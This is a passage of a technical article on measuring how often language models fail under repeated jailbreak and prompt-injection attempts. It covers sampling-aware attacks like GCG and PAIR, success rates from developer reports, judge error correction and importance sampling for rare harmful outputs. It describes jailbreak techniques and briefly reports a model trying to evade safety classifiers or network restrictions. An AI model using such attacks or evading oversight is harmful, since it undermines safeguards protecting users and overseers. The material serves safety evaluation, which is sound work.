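An evaluator with a fixed computing budget can draw more answers to one prompt or run an automated search for a prompt with a higher p. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They ran five existing attacks on the first 100 requests of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and saved the prompt from every step. They then drew many answers to each saved prompt at temperature 0.7.

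One step of search took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as generating one 256-token answer. Even so, attacks that rely on search tend to use almost all their computation on search and test only one greedily decoded answer at the end.

The table shows success rates for GCG, the attack that adds a string of tokens to the request. The last two models have extra defenses. One uses circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful answers inside the network, and the other has learned to refuse even after it has begun to comply.

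| Model | 5 steps, 1 answer | 5 steps, 50 answers | 250 steps, 1 answer | 250 steps, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

A GCG step takes about as much computation as generating 92 answers, so 250 steps and one answer take as much as generating about 23,000 answers. Five steps and 50 answers take as much as generating 510, or one forty-fifth of the computation, and did at least as well on all four models. Across the five attacks, Beyer and colleagues found that sampling 100 to 200 answers per prompt matched the harm found by the original versions with the least computation, up to a hundred times less than the originals used. For the same amount of computation, sampling raised the success rate by up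 to 37 percentage points.

The hundredfold saving is the best case, and the target was low because the original attacks each tested one greedy answer. Sampling alone fell short for the model in the last row of the table, where 50 answers succeeded on only 4% of requests after five steps, compared with 52% after 250 steps. An evaluator who skipped the long search would have judged this model far safer than it was. For a well-defended model, a sensible plan is to sample first, then run a long search on the requests that still show no failures, and sample again.

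In a separate test of Llama 3.1 8B with no search, sampling 50 answers to the unaltered requests gave a success rate of 46%, and sampling 1,000 gave 65%. Success over 1,000 answers was highest near temperature 1.0 and fell at higher temperatures as the text became incoherent. Unlike Howard and colleagues' study, this test did not remove unlikely tokens. That difference probably explains why refusals kept weakening up to temperature 2.0 in their study, while harmful answers became rarer at high temperatures in this one.

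The experiments also show that search mainly made refusals less frequent and did little to make the compliant answers more harmful. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent an attack called PAIR, produced clearly better prompts as the search went on. An attack that checks an answer at every step can therefore seem to improve its prompts when it is only making more attempts, so Beyer and colleagues, in a position paper, ask researchers to separate single-trial results from best-of-many results.

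After 250 steps, Gemma 3 1B looked 17 points safer than Llama 3.1 8B when the test used one answer per request, but eight points less safe when it used 50. The eight-point gap is weak evidence by itself, because with 100 requests it is about 1.5 standard errors, treating the two results as independent. The evidence that Gemma's 17-point lead disappeared is stronger.

All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the compute figures are counts of arithmetic operations, not prices. An attacker on a commercial service pays for each answer, and hundreds of nearly identical requests may attract attention. An evaluator without access to a model's weights cannot run GCG on it directly, but can still draw 200 answers if the developer allows it.

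### What developers report about frontier models

There is much less public data on how often the largest models fail when someone repeats a harmful request. Beyer and colleagues write that sampling a fixed prompt many times at temperature 1 can often get harmful answers from frontier models too, citing 2025 experiments by Hughes and colleagues. Those experiments mostly used altered versions of each request and tested the fixed prompt only as a secondary check. Commercial chatbots may also have filters that block a harmful answer after the model has written it, so p can differ between the model and the product.

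The clearest figures by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Obeying such instructions is a different failure from complying with a user's harmful request. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt on every target had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The lower measured rates suggest that some targets were much harder to break than others.

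Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, separates results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards, which reveals a difference between tasks that a single average would hide. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a coding task failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

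Figures from the same developer can still have different denominators. Anthropic's post on browser agents reports a 1.4% success rate against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, for an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts in each test environment. That is the share of attacks that succeeded, whereas ASR@100 is the share of environments in which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. In a hypothetical test with 30 environments, 1.4% would be 42 successes out of 3,000 attempts. Those could all be in one environment or spread across all 30, so ASR@100 could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

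Other developers publish less detail. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave a single robustness score for prompt injection, which was 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and 0.998 for an earlier model, and that Google and Meta gave no number in their cards. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose about 18-fold between the two OpenAI models, from 0.2% to 3.7%, although the score fell by less than 4%.

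Headline refusal rates are usually averages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an average doesn't show how often repeated attempts would succeed. As with systems A and B earlier, ten attempts at each request could succeed on anywhere from 8.5% to 59% of the requests, depending on how the failures are spread across them.

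Monitoring real use gives another kind of average. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate helps estimate how many incidents to expect in similar traffic, but it cannot show how often the model would fail on a particular request that an attacker repeats.

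In a September 2026 update to its alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". When refusal tests find no failures, developers could make the results much easier to interpret by publishing the number of answers per request, the sampling settings and ASR@N for several values of N. They could do this without revealing the requests.

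## Correcting for judge errors when many answers are scored

Failure rates from repeated sampling include the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers is accurate enough for many tests with one answer per request. But if a model never fails and the judge scores 100 of its answers to the same request, there is a 63% chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one, in which case ASR@100 would count the request as a success for the attacker.

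The table gives the chance that a judge flags at least one answer to a request when all the answers are harmless, assuming the judge's errors are independent.

| False-positive rate per answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Angell and colleagues worked at the scale shown in the last column. Even if every flag on Olmo-3-7B's answers was a mistake, their judge's false-positive rate on that model would be only about 0.002%, assuming the errors were evenly spread. Few judges have been shown to have a rate that low on other models' answers.

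Missed failures, by contrast, make the measured failure rate too low. If p is 1% and the judge catches 80% of harmful answers, it will flag at least one of 100 answers 55% of the time, instead of the 63% expected if it caught them all. Random misses matter less as answers accumulate, because the judge has to catch only one failure per request. But a judge that cannot recognize harmful text in Zulu will miss it in all 100 answers, so scoring more answers doesn't correct systematic misses like this one.

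### The correction and its limit

Let q be the share of answers that the judge flags, f the share of harmless answers that it flags (the false-positive rate) and s the share of harmful answers that it flags (the sensitivity). Harmful answers contribute s · p to q, and harmless ones contribute f · (1 − p):

q = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = p · (s − f), so

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

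This correction comes from 1978 work on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. If a judge with f = 1% and s = 90% flags 1.8% of answers, the corrected failure rate is 0.8/89, or 0.9%. If f is really 1.5%, the corrected rate is 0.3%, and if f is 2%, the formula gives a negative number.

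The result therefore depends heavily on how well the evaluator knows f. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate:

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² · s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of answers that the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labelled to measure f and s. Scoring more answers shrinks only the first term, and the third term is close to zero when p is small, so the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from f. With 1,000 harmless answers labelled by hand, the 95% margin on p in the example is about 0.7 percentage points however many answers the judge scores, which is too wide to distinguish a true p of 0.1% from zero.

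Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 48,000 human labels on harmless answers. Labelling 48,000 randomly chosen answers by hand instead would measure a p of 0.1% to within 0.03 points, so the judge would no longer be worth using. In general, when f is larger than p, direct human labels give a more precise estimate than the same number of labels used to correct the judge.

The formula also corrects only an average rate. To apply it to a worst-case measure such as ASR@100, an evaluator has to replace f with the chance that a request with 100 harmless answers gets at least one flag. That chance is 63% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 39% if it flags 0.5%, and 78% if it flags 1.5%. A request with exactly one harmful answer gets a flag 96% of the time. At the 1% error rate, the denominator s − f therefore falls from 89 points to 33, so an error in the inputs distorts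 the corrected rate almost three times as much.

Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes, if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. On biology questions, s − f for one judge was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error more than tenfold. Correcting both models' biology scores with shared error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Fiedler advises evaluators to report s − f for each model separately and to treat every corrected figure with caution when s − f is low.

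Safety comparisons have the same weakness. In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two models on 313 harmful requests, reading the automated scores off a chart. According to the automated judge, OpenAI's o1 behaved safely 87.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%, a highly significant difference. According to human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was not significant.

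### One set of answers, three success rates

In the 100-answer test of Llama 2-7B described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues also used a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences. It counted attacks as successful for 80% of the 50 requests, compared with 100% for keyword matching and 50% for Qwen3-30B following the written StrongREJECT rubric. One author read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42%.

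The gap was wider for attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Over three models and 50 requests, these attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric. They ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successes.

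The classifier is not always more lenient than the rubric-based judge. For the DeepInception attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the rubric-based judge found 56.

These figures compare whole procedures, because answers were not selected the same way for every judge. Keyword matching counted a request if any answer lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier judged one answer per request, picked by a separate scoring model. The rubric-based judge scored every answer in the main benchmark and kept the highest score, but the description of the 100-answer test also mentions selection by the scoring model. If the rubric-based judge scored only one selected answer per request in that test, its 50% figure could be lower than if it had scored all 100.

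Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and claim no statistical significance. The difference between 100% and 50% is still hard to attribute to chance if the judges scored the same saved answers, as the paper reports, because all 25 disagreements go in one direction. The difference between 50% and 42% is only four requests. The rubric also includes an instruction to give the higher score when in doubt. That may be sensible for a single answer, but it raises the risk of a false alarm when only the highest of 100 scores counts.

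### Judges on attacked and unusual answers

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary refusals and harmful answers. Attacks produce stranger text, and several recent studies have measured how this affects judges' accuracy.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers produced under attack. The best judge, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores each separately. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. At those rates, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless answers is 45% for the first set and 33% for the second. But the second set contains no refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. A model that mostly refuses would probably trigger fewer false alarms, so an evaluator should measure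 f on answers from the model under test.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced subset, four widely used judges did little better than chance. The title overstates the problem somewhat, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The flagged answers are still the relevant ones for a worst-of-N test, since they determine its result.

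The study also multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes a request and samples an answer to each version, from the highest success rate to the lowest. This correction is rough because a request with 20 flagged answers is more likely to include a real failure than a request with one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. This only helps if some of the flags can be right, because a request that the model never fails on will also collect 20 false alarms if enough answers are sampled.

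*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports the most detailed audit. Two judges scored the same 12 million answers from Qwen2.5-3B to requests with random noise added. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Without seeing the judges' verdicts, Biroli then hand-labelled 500 answers from a separate run of 400 requests with 10,000 answers each. Only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. On the 20 requests that the model resisted best, 2 of 97 answers flagged by Granite alone were harmful, so the failure rate measured with Granite on those requests was almost entirely judge error.

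Those counts imply a false-positive rate of about 3.9% for Granite and 0.06% for HarmBench. Even a rate of 0.06% produces six false alarms per request when each request has 10,000 answers. Granite flagged at least one answer for all 400 requests, and HarmBench did so for 395. Both judges flagged the same answer at least once for 361 requests.

Requiring two judges to agree raises precision to 88% in this audit, but it would be higher if the judges' errors were independent. Both judges would then flag a harmless answer about 0.002% of the time, and the audit implies a rate roughly seven times that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* treats agreement between its own two automated judges as corroborating evidence, not human validation.

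Most of the harmful answers were probably among those that neither judge flagged. Biroli checked 96 of these and found 3 harmful, counting partial or degraded help as harmful. At that 3% rate, the 3.8 million unflagged answers would include about 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as the two judges caught together. The 95% interval for the rate is 1% to 9%, and even at 1% the judges would have missed more harmful answers than they caught. Granite caught 85% of the harmful answers that at least one judge had flagged, but its estimated sensitivity over all harmful answers was only about 17%.

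By the same calculation, about 3.7% of all the answers were harmful, which is close to the 4.4% that Granite flagged. The two rates are close because Granite's many false alarms happened to offset its many misses. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have concluded that the judge was accurate.

### Checking the answers by hand

An evaluator should save every answer and score the same set with every judge, so that differences between the rates come from the judges and not from new samples or different selection rules. If an attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search, a different judge should give the final score, because the search may have found answers that the first judge scores wrongly. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-30B both guided one of the attacks and scored its results.

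People should then read the flagged answers, ideally all of them, and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers to each of 300 requests and flags 400 of the 30,000. Reviewers read all 400 and find 120 real failures, spread over 40 requests. They also read 1,000 unflagged answers and find no failures, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of the unflagged answers, or about 89, are failures. The average failure rate is then between 0.4% and 0.7%. ASR@100 is at least 13%, and could be as high as 43% if the missed failures all belong to different requests outside those 40. Reading 10,000 unflagged answers without finding a failure would lower the 43% to 16%.

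This approach doesn't need an estimate of f, because the reviewers remove the false alarms directly. If they only need ASR@N, they can stop reading a request's flagged answers at the first real failure. To estimate p, they have to read all the flagged answers or a random share of them. Reading a random share is risky for ASR@N, because a reviewer who reads a third of the flagged answers will miss a request's only real failure two times out of three.

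Reviewers can also check more of the doubtful cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) checked 100 randomly chosen answers and recommends a further check that oversamples answers near the line between a safe reply and a non-refusal. The evaluator then has to weight each group by its share of all the answers, as Biroli did, or the doubtful cases will distort the estimate.

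Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defense. This is enough to catch a badly broken judge, but not to show that the judge is reliable when only the worst of many answers counts. If 100 harmless answers produce no false alarms, f could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate the next 100 harmless answers would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

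The evaluator therefore needs to test the judge on the whole worst-of-N procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues also argue. This means running the procedure on requests with N answers each, having people read every flagged answer, and counting the requests that had only false flags. Dividing that count by the number of requests with no real failure gives the false-positive rate for ASR@N. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 requests with no real failures and no false flags. With 100 answers per request, the judge must score 5,900 answers, but people need to read only the flagged ones and a sample of the rest.

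Human labels have errors too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a manual review of 90 labelling assignments agreed with the original labels 95% of the time. If reviewers wrongly call even 1% of harmless answers harmful, they cannot establish that a judge's false-positive rate is 0.1%. A second person who doesn't know the first verdict should therefore read any answer that determines whether a request counts as a failure.

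Some metrics depend less on rare judge errors. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal only if it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers will almost never raise a failed jailbreak's success rate above 75%. But the threshold also excludes a jailbreak that works once in 100 attempts.

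## Estimating failures too rare to count directly

Even with a perfect judge, counting failures becomes impractical once they are rare enough. Measuring the per-attempt failure probability p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, so if p is one in a billion, the evaluator needs about 100 billion answers. Failures that rare still matter for a widely used system, because a billion attempts a day would produce about one failure a day. Importance sampling can avoid most of this sampling. The evaluator draws answers from a different model that fails often, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

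### Weighting answers from a model that fails more often

Call the model under test the target and the other model the proposal. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the target and the proposal give answer y to a fixed request. As before, R(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(y) · R(y) = Σ Q(y) · [ P(y) / Q(y) ] · R(y)

Both sums run over all possible answers. The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, so the evaluator can estimate it from n such answers:

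estimate of p = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · R(yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y) / Q(y)

The ratio w(y) is the answer's weight. If the proposal gives a harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the target does, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The software computes the weight by running both models over the finished answer and multiplying the ratios of their token probabilities. P has to describe the system as deployed, including its temperature and top-p settings.

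The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every failure that the target can produce. This support condition requires Q(y) to be above zero wherever P(y) · R(y) is. It usually holds because language models give every token some probability, but sampling the proposal with top-p can break it by removing tokens that the target might produce.

The ideal proposal is

Q\*(y) = P(y) · R(y) / p

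The ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target distribution. Every answer then has a weight of exactly p, the failure probability, so one sample would be enough. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but a practical proposal should aim to make failures common while preserving their relative probabilities.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the estimate's error into two parts that correspond to these aims:

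relative variance = (1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are failures, and D is the variance of those failures' weights divided by the square of their mean weight.

Suppose p is 0.01%, the proposal fails 20% of the time, and all failures have equal weight. Each weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 answers the evaluator would see about 100 failures, giving an estimate of 100 · 0.0005/500, or 0.01%. D is zero, so the relative variance is 4/500 and the relative error is its square root, about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many, to reach the same relative error.

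The savings are smaller in practice because the weights are never equal. Each weight is a product over tokens, so small differences between the proposal and the target compound. If the proposal gives every token in a 100-token answer 5% less probability than the target does, the answer's weight is about 170. A model's written reasoning can reach 10,000 tokens, and at that length a shortfall of 0.1% per token gives a weight of about 22,000.

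The effective sample size measures how much uneven weights cost:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, computed over the failures, is the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision. If 99 of the 100 failures in the example had equal weights and the last had a weight 100 times as large, the effective sample size would be 3.9. The relative error would rise from 9% to about 50%, and the saving over direct sampling would fall from 2,500-fold to about 80-fold. The evaluator also has to build the proposal and run two models on every answer.

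### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

An estimate can be wrong even when its effective sample size is high. Suppose the target can fail in two ways: it complies with the harmful request immediately, or it refuses first and then complies. Each has a probability of 0.005%, so p is 0.01%. The proposal complies immediately in 20% of its answers, but refuses first and then complies in only one in a million.

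In 500 samples, the evaluator will almost certainly see only immediate compliance. The estimate will then be about 0.005%, half the true value. The weights will be equal, and the test will show 100 failures and an apparent error of 9%. About one test in 2,000 will include a refusal followed by instructions. That answer's weight of 50 raises the estimate to 10%, a thousand times the true value. The average over all possible tests is still correct, but nearly every evaluator would publish a number that is too low.

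Yang and colleagues likewise note that failures missing from the sample cannot lower the effective sample size. Drawing half of the answers from the target caps every weight at 2, which prevents the jump to 10%. It does little to correct the low estimates, because 250 direct samples have only about a 1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 20,000 answers.

A more useful check is to compute the weights of failures found in some other way, such as by direct sampling on a similar request or with a differently built proposal. Each weight takes one pass through each model. In the example, any refusal followed by instructions would have a weight of 50, compared with 0.00025 for immediate compliance, which would show that the proposal was missing the first kind of failure.

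### A steered copy of the target

Angell and colleagues use a steered copy of the target model as the proposal distribution. They adjust the copy's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and a strength setting controls how far it departs from the original. Stronger steering produces more failures but also makes the importance weights more uneven.

Two further settings keep the steered copy close to the original model. Mixing blends the two models' probabilities at every token, which guarantees the support condition. Switching uses the steered copy for only the first few tokens, then lets the original model finish the answer. After the switch, the two probabilities are identical, so only the opening affects the weight. Switching works well if the opening usually determines whether the model complies.

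They choose the three settings with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for finding a good proposal within a family. They first draw answers using randomly chosen settings. For each candidate φ they then compute

−(1/k) · Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · R(yᵢ) · log Q_φ(yᵢ)

where k is the number of saved answers and the weights compare the target with the random settings that produced them. The best candidate has the lowest value. Only failures contribute to the sum, and the ones that the target is more likely to produce count for more, so the method favours settings that make the target's own typical failures common. Trying another candidate takes one pass over the saved answers instead of a new round of sampling. However, a kind of failure that is absent from those answers cannot influence the choice.

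Angell and colleagues tuned the settings on 10% of their 313 harmful requests, then used one proposal per target model for every request. The tuned proposal had a lower error than any other steering strength they tried, measured against reference values from 10,000 direct samples. They also found more requests with a failure probability above zero using 500 importance samples per request than using 1,000 direct samples.

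The method was also tested on ordinary questions, 20 that invite flattery and 20 that invite made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

### How far the evidence goes

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This factor is the ratio of the sample sizes they compared, 10,000 against 1,000 or 500. They did not measure how many samples each method needs to reach the same error. The true reduction could be larger, because the reference values from direct sampling are imprecise for rare failures. At a failure probability of 0.01%, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average.

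A footnote illustrating this uncertainty misprints the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 10 failures in 10,000 samples as 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The upper end should be about 1.8 × 10⁻³.

The comparison also leaves out every request that had no failures in 10,000 direct samples. This removed few requests for the weakest model, but about 73% for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, the safest models. Evaluators most need the method for these excluded requests, and the comparison doesn't show whether it works on them.

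Leaving them out also distorts the results for the rarest failures that remain. A request with a p of 0.001% has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 samples. If it does, its reference value is at least ten times too high (0.01% or more), and a correct importance-sampling estimate will look too low.

The lowest estimate above zero that Angell and colleagues report is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², for one request to Phi-4. Direct sampling could never confirm it, and it is doubtful because the method estimates how often the judge flags an answer, including false alarms. The estimate would be right only if the judge flagged one in 200 billion of Phi-4's answers to that request, and no judge has been shown to have a false-alarm rate anywhere near that low. The steered copy probably produced failures that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed the answers that the judge would flag in practice.

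Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, choosing ones whose probability they could compute accurately. Their main event is that a particular token appears in a short text. At every step of an ordinary run, the model assigns that token a probability. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears or the text ends gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears. With about a million runs, they measured a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to within 1%.

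As the proposal, they use a copy of the target trained to produce the event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested this on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. Getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. Including the training, this reduced computing time about 950-fold.

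For more common events, training wasted computing time. When the event was three words in a given order, with a probability of 0.26%, importance sampling took about 59 times as much computing time as direct sampling. For similar events, the two methods took the same computing time at a probability somewhere between 0.01% and 0.003%.

These results show that importance sampling can work at probabilities of 10⁻⁹, but they don't show that it works for harmful answers. Yang and colleagues could train directly on the probability of the chosen token, but harmful advice can take many forms, and no formula gives its probability at each step. Even allowing three required words to appear in any order, instead of a fixed order, cut the largest saving in samples from 2,090-fold to 196-fold.

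Both methods need the model's weights, so outside evaluators cannot use them on a closed model, though its developer can.

### Rare outputs over random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates a different quantity, the probability that a random input, such as a string of English words or hexadecimal digits, makes a model output one particular token. The models always choose the most probable next token, so the randomness comes from the input.

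They tested small transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true token probabilities, then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had a budget of roughly 65,000 runs. The reference probabilities are rough near 10⁻⁹, because 4.3 billion runs produce only about four occurrences of a token that rare.

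Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. One uses gradients to favor tokens that make the failure more likely, treating each position separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, need no example of the rare output. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses it to estimate how often the gap would be zero. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final internal activations for about 65,000 inputs and splits each set of activations into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial samples.

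The table shows typical error factors, converted from Wu and Hilton's squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A value of 5 means an estimate was typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 11 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 7.5 |
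| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was more accurate, and the random walk did best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But all of these figures overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. An evaluator facing an unknown failure would not have those probabilities.

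Extrapolation is still of interest because, unlike importance sampling, it does not have to find an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that cannot feasibly be reversed. No search will find an input that produces a chosen code, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. However, extrapolation gives an estimate without an example of the failure to check it against. More samples improved quadratic logit decomposition only up to a point, because the method wrongly assumes that its two parts are independent.

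*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) extends this work with a method that adaptively samples a trained transformer's internal activations. For now, the method suits research on deterministic models with a precisely defined distribution of inputs. It does not estimate how often a chatbot will fail when given the same request repeatedly.

### Searching with the target model alone

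Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, need only the model's answers, not its weights. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores possible answers through a long series of small random changes. The procedure cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and scores the result. If the score s goes up, the new version replaces the old one. If it goes down, the new version replaces the old one with probability

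exp( −λ · (s_old − s_new) )

A larger λ pushes the chain harder towards high scores. Dorman and colleagues run chains with many values of λ, add some ordinary samples, and use a reweighting method from physics to recover the original probabilities. Because the model generates every new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the calculation.

Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read. Direct sampling and the chains each used about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced no examples for many of the extreme readability scores. The chains covered the whole range and reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower, with narrower relative error bars. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the most extreme estimates by almost their full size, so they regard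 those estimates as correct only to the order of magnitude.

Nobody knows the true values at probabilities that low, but Yang and colleagues tested the method on tokens with known probabilities. It estimated 0.060% for a true probability of 0.062%, and 0.0007% for a true probability of 0.0011%. For three rarer tokens, with probabilities from 2 × 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻⁸, it found no examples and estimated zero. The standard convergence test can miss this problem because chains that all fail to find the event still agree. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and did not tune the settings to each token, so a more careful user might get better results.

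The method also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer approaches failure. If a judge only labels answers "harmful" or "harmless", the chain has nothing to guide it until it reaches a failure by chance. A judge that grades answers from 0 to 1 could help, if moving to partly harmful answers brings the chain closer to fully harmful ones.

Another way to use only the target model is to divide a rare failure into more common stages. Suppose 0.1% of answers open with a compliant phrase, 10% of those are harmful, and no other answers are. An evaluator can generate 20,000 openings of five tokens each, find about 20 compliant ones, and complete each one 50 times, with answers of 300 tokens. Multiplying the two measured rates gives an estimate of p with a relative error of about 24%. This takes about 400,000 tokens, while direct sampling would need about 51 million for the same relative error.

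*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea. The method regularly moves the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure. It needs no training and no proposal model, and it was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety-related tasks. It can still miss a failure that begins with an opening that seems safe, such as a refusal followed by instructions.

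### Choosing a method

If p is probably above about 0.01%, direct sampling is usually the best choice, because it needs no proposal and supports the exact bounds described earlier. For rarer failures, a developer with access to the weights can use a steered copy after checking it on requests where direct sampling still finds failures. An evaluator who can only request answers can try Markov chain Monte Carlo or staged sampling. Both require a service that continues partly written answers. Markov chain Monte Carlo also needs a graded score, while staged sampling needs a way to recognize promising openings.

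The published result should include the number of failures found, their effective sample size, and the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight. If one answer accounts for most of the estimate, another run could easily give a very different number.

A report of an importance sampling estimate should also include a bound from direct sampling. If importance sampling gives an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 direct samples contain no failures, the direct samples show only that the probability is below 0.03%, at 95% confidence. That bound is 3,000 times higher than the estimate, but it holds even if the proposal distribution missed the most common type of failure.

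## Predicting failures at larger numbers of attempts and users

An evaluator can test only a limited number of requests, each a limited number of times, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of messages. Forecasting a chatbot's failures can involve extrapolating from a few attempts on each request to many attempts on the same requests, or from the tested requests to a much larger number of similar ones.

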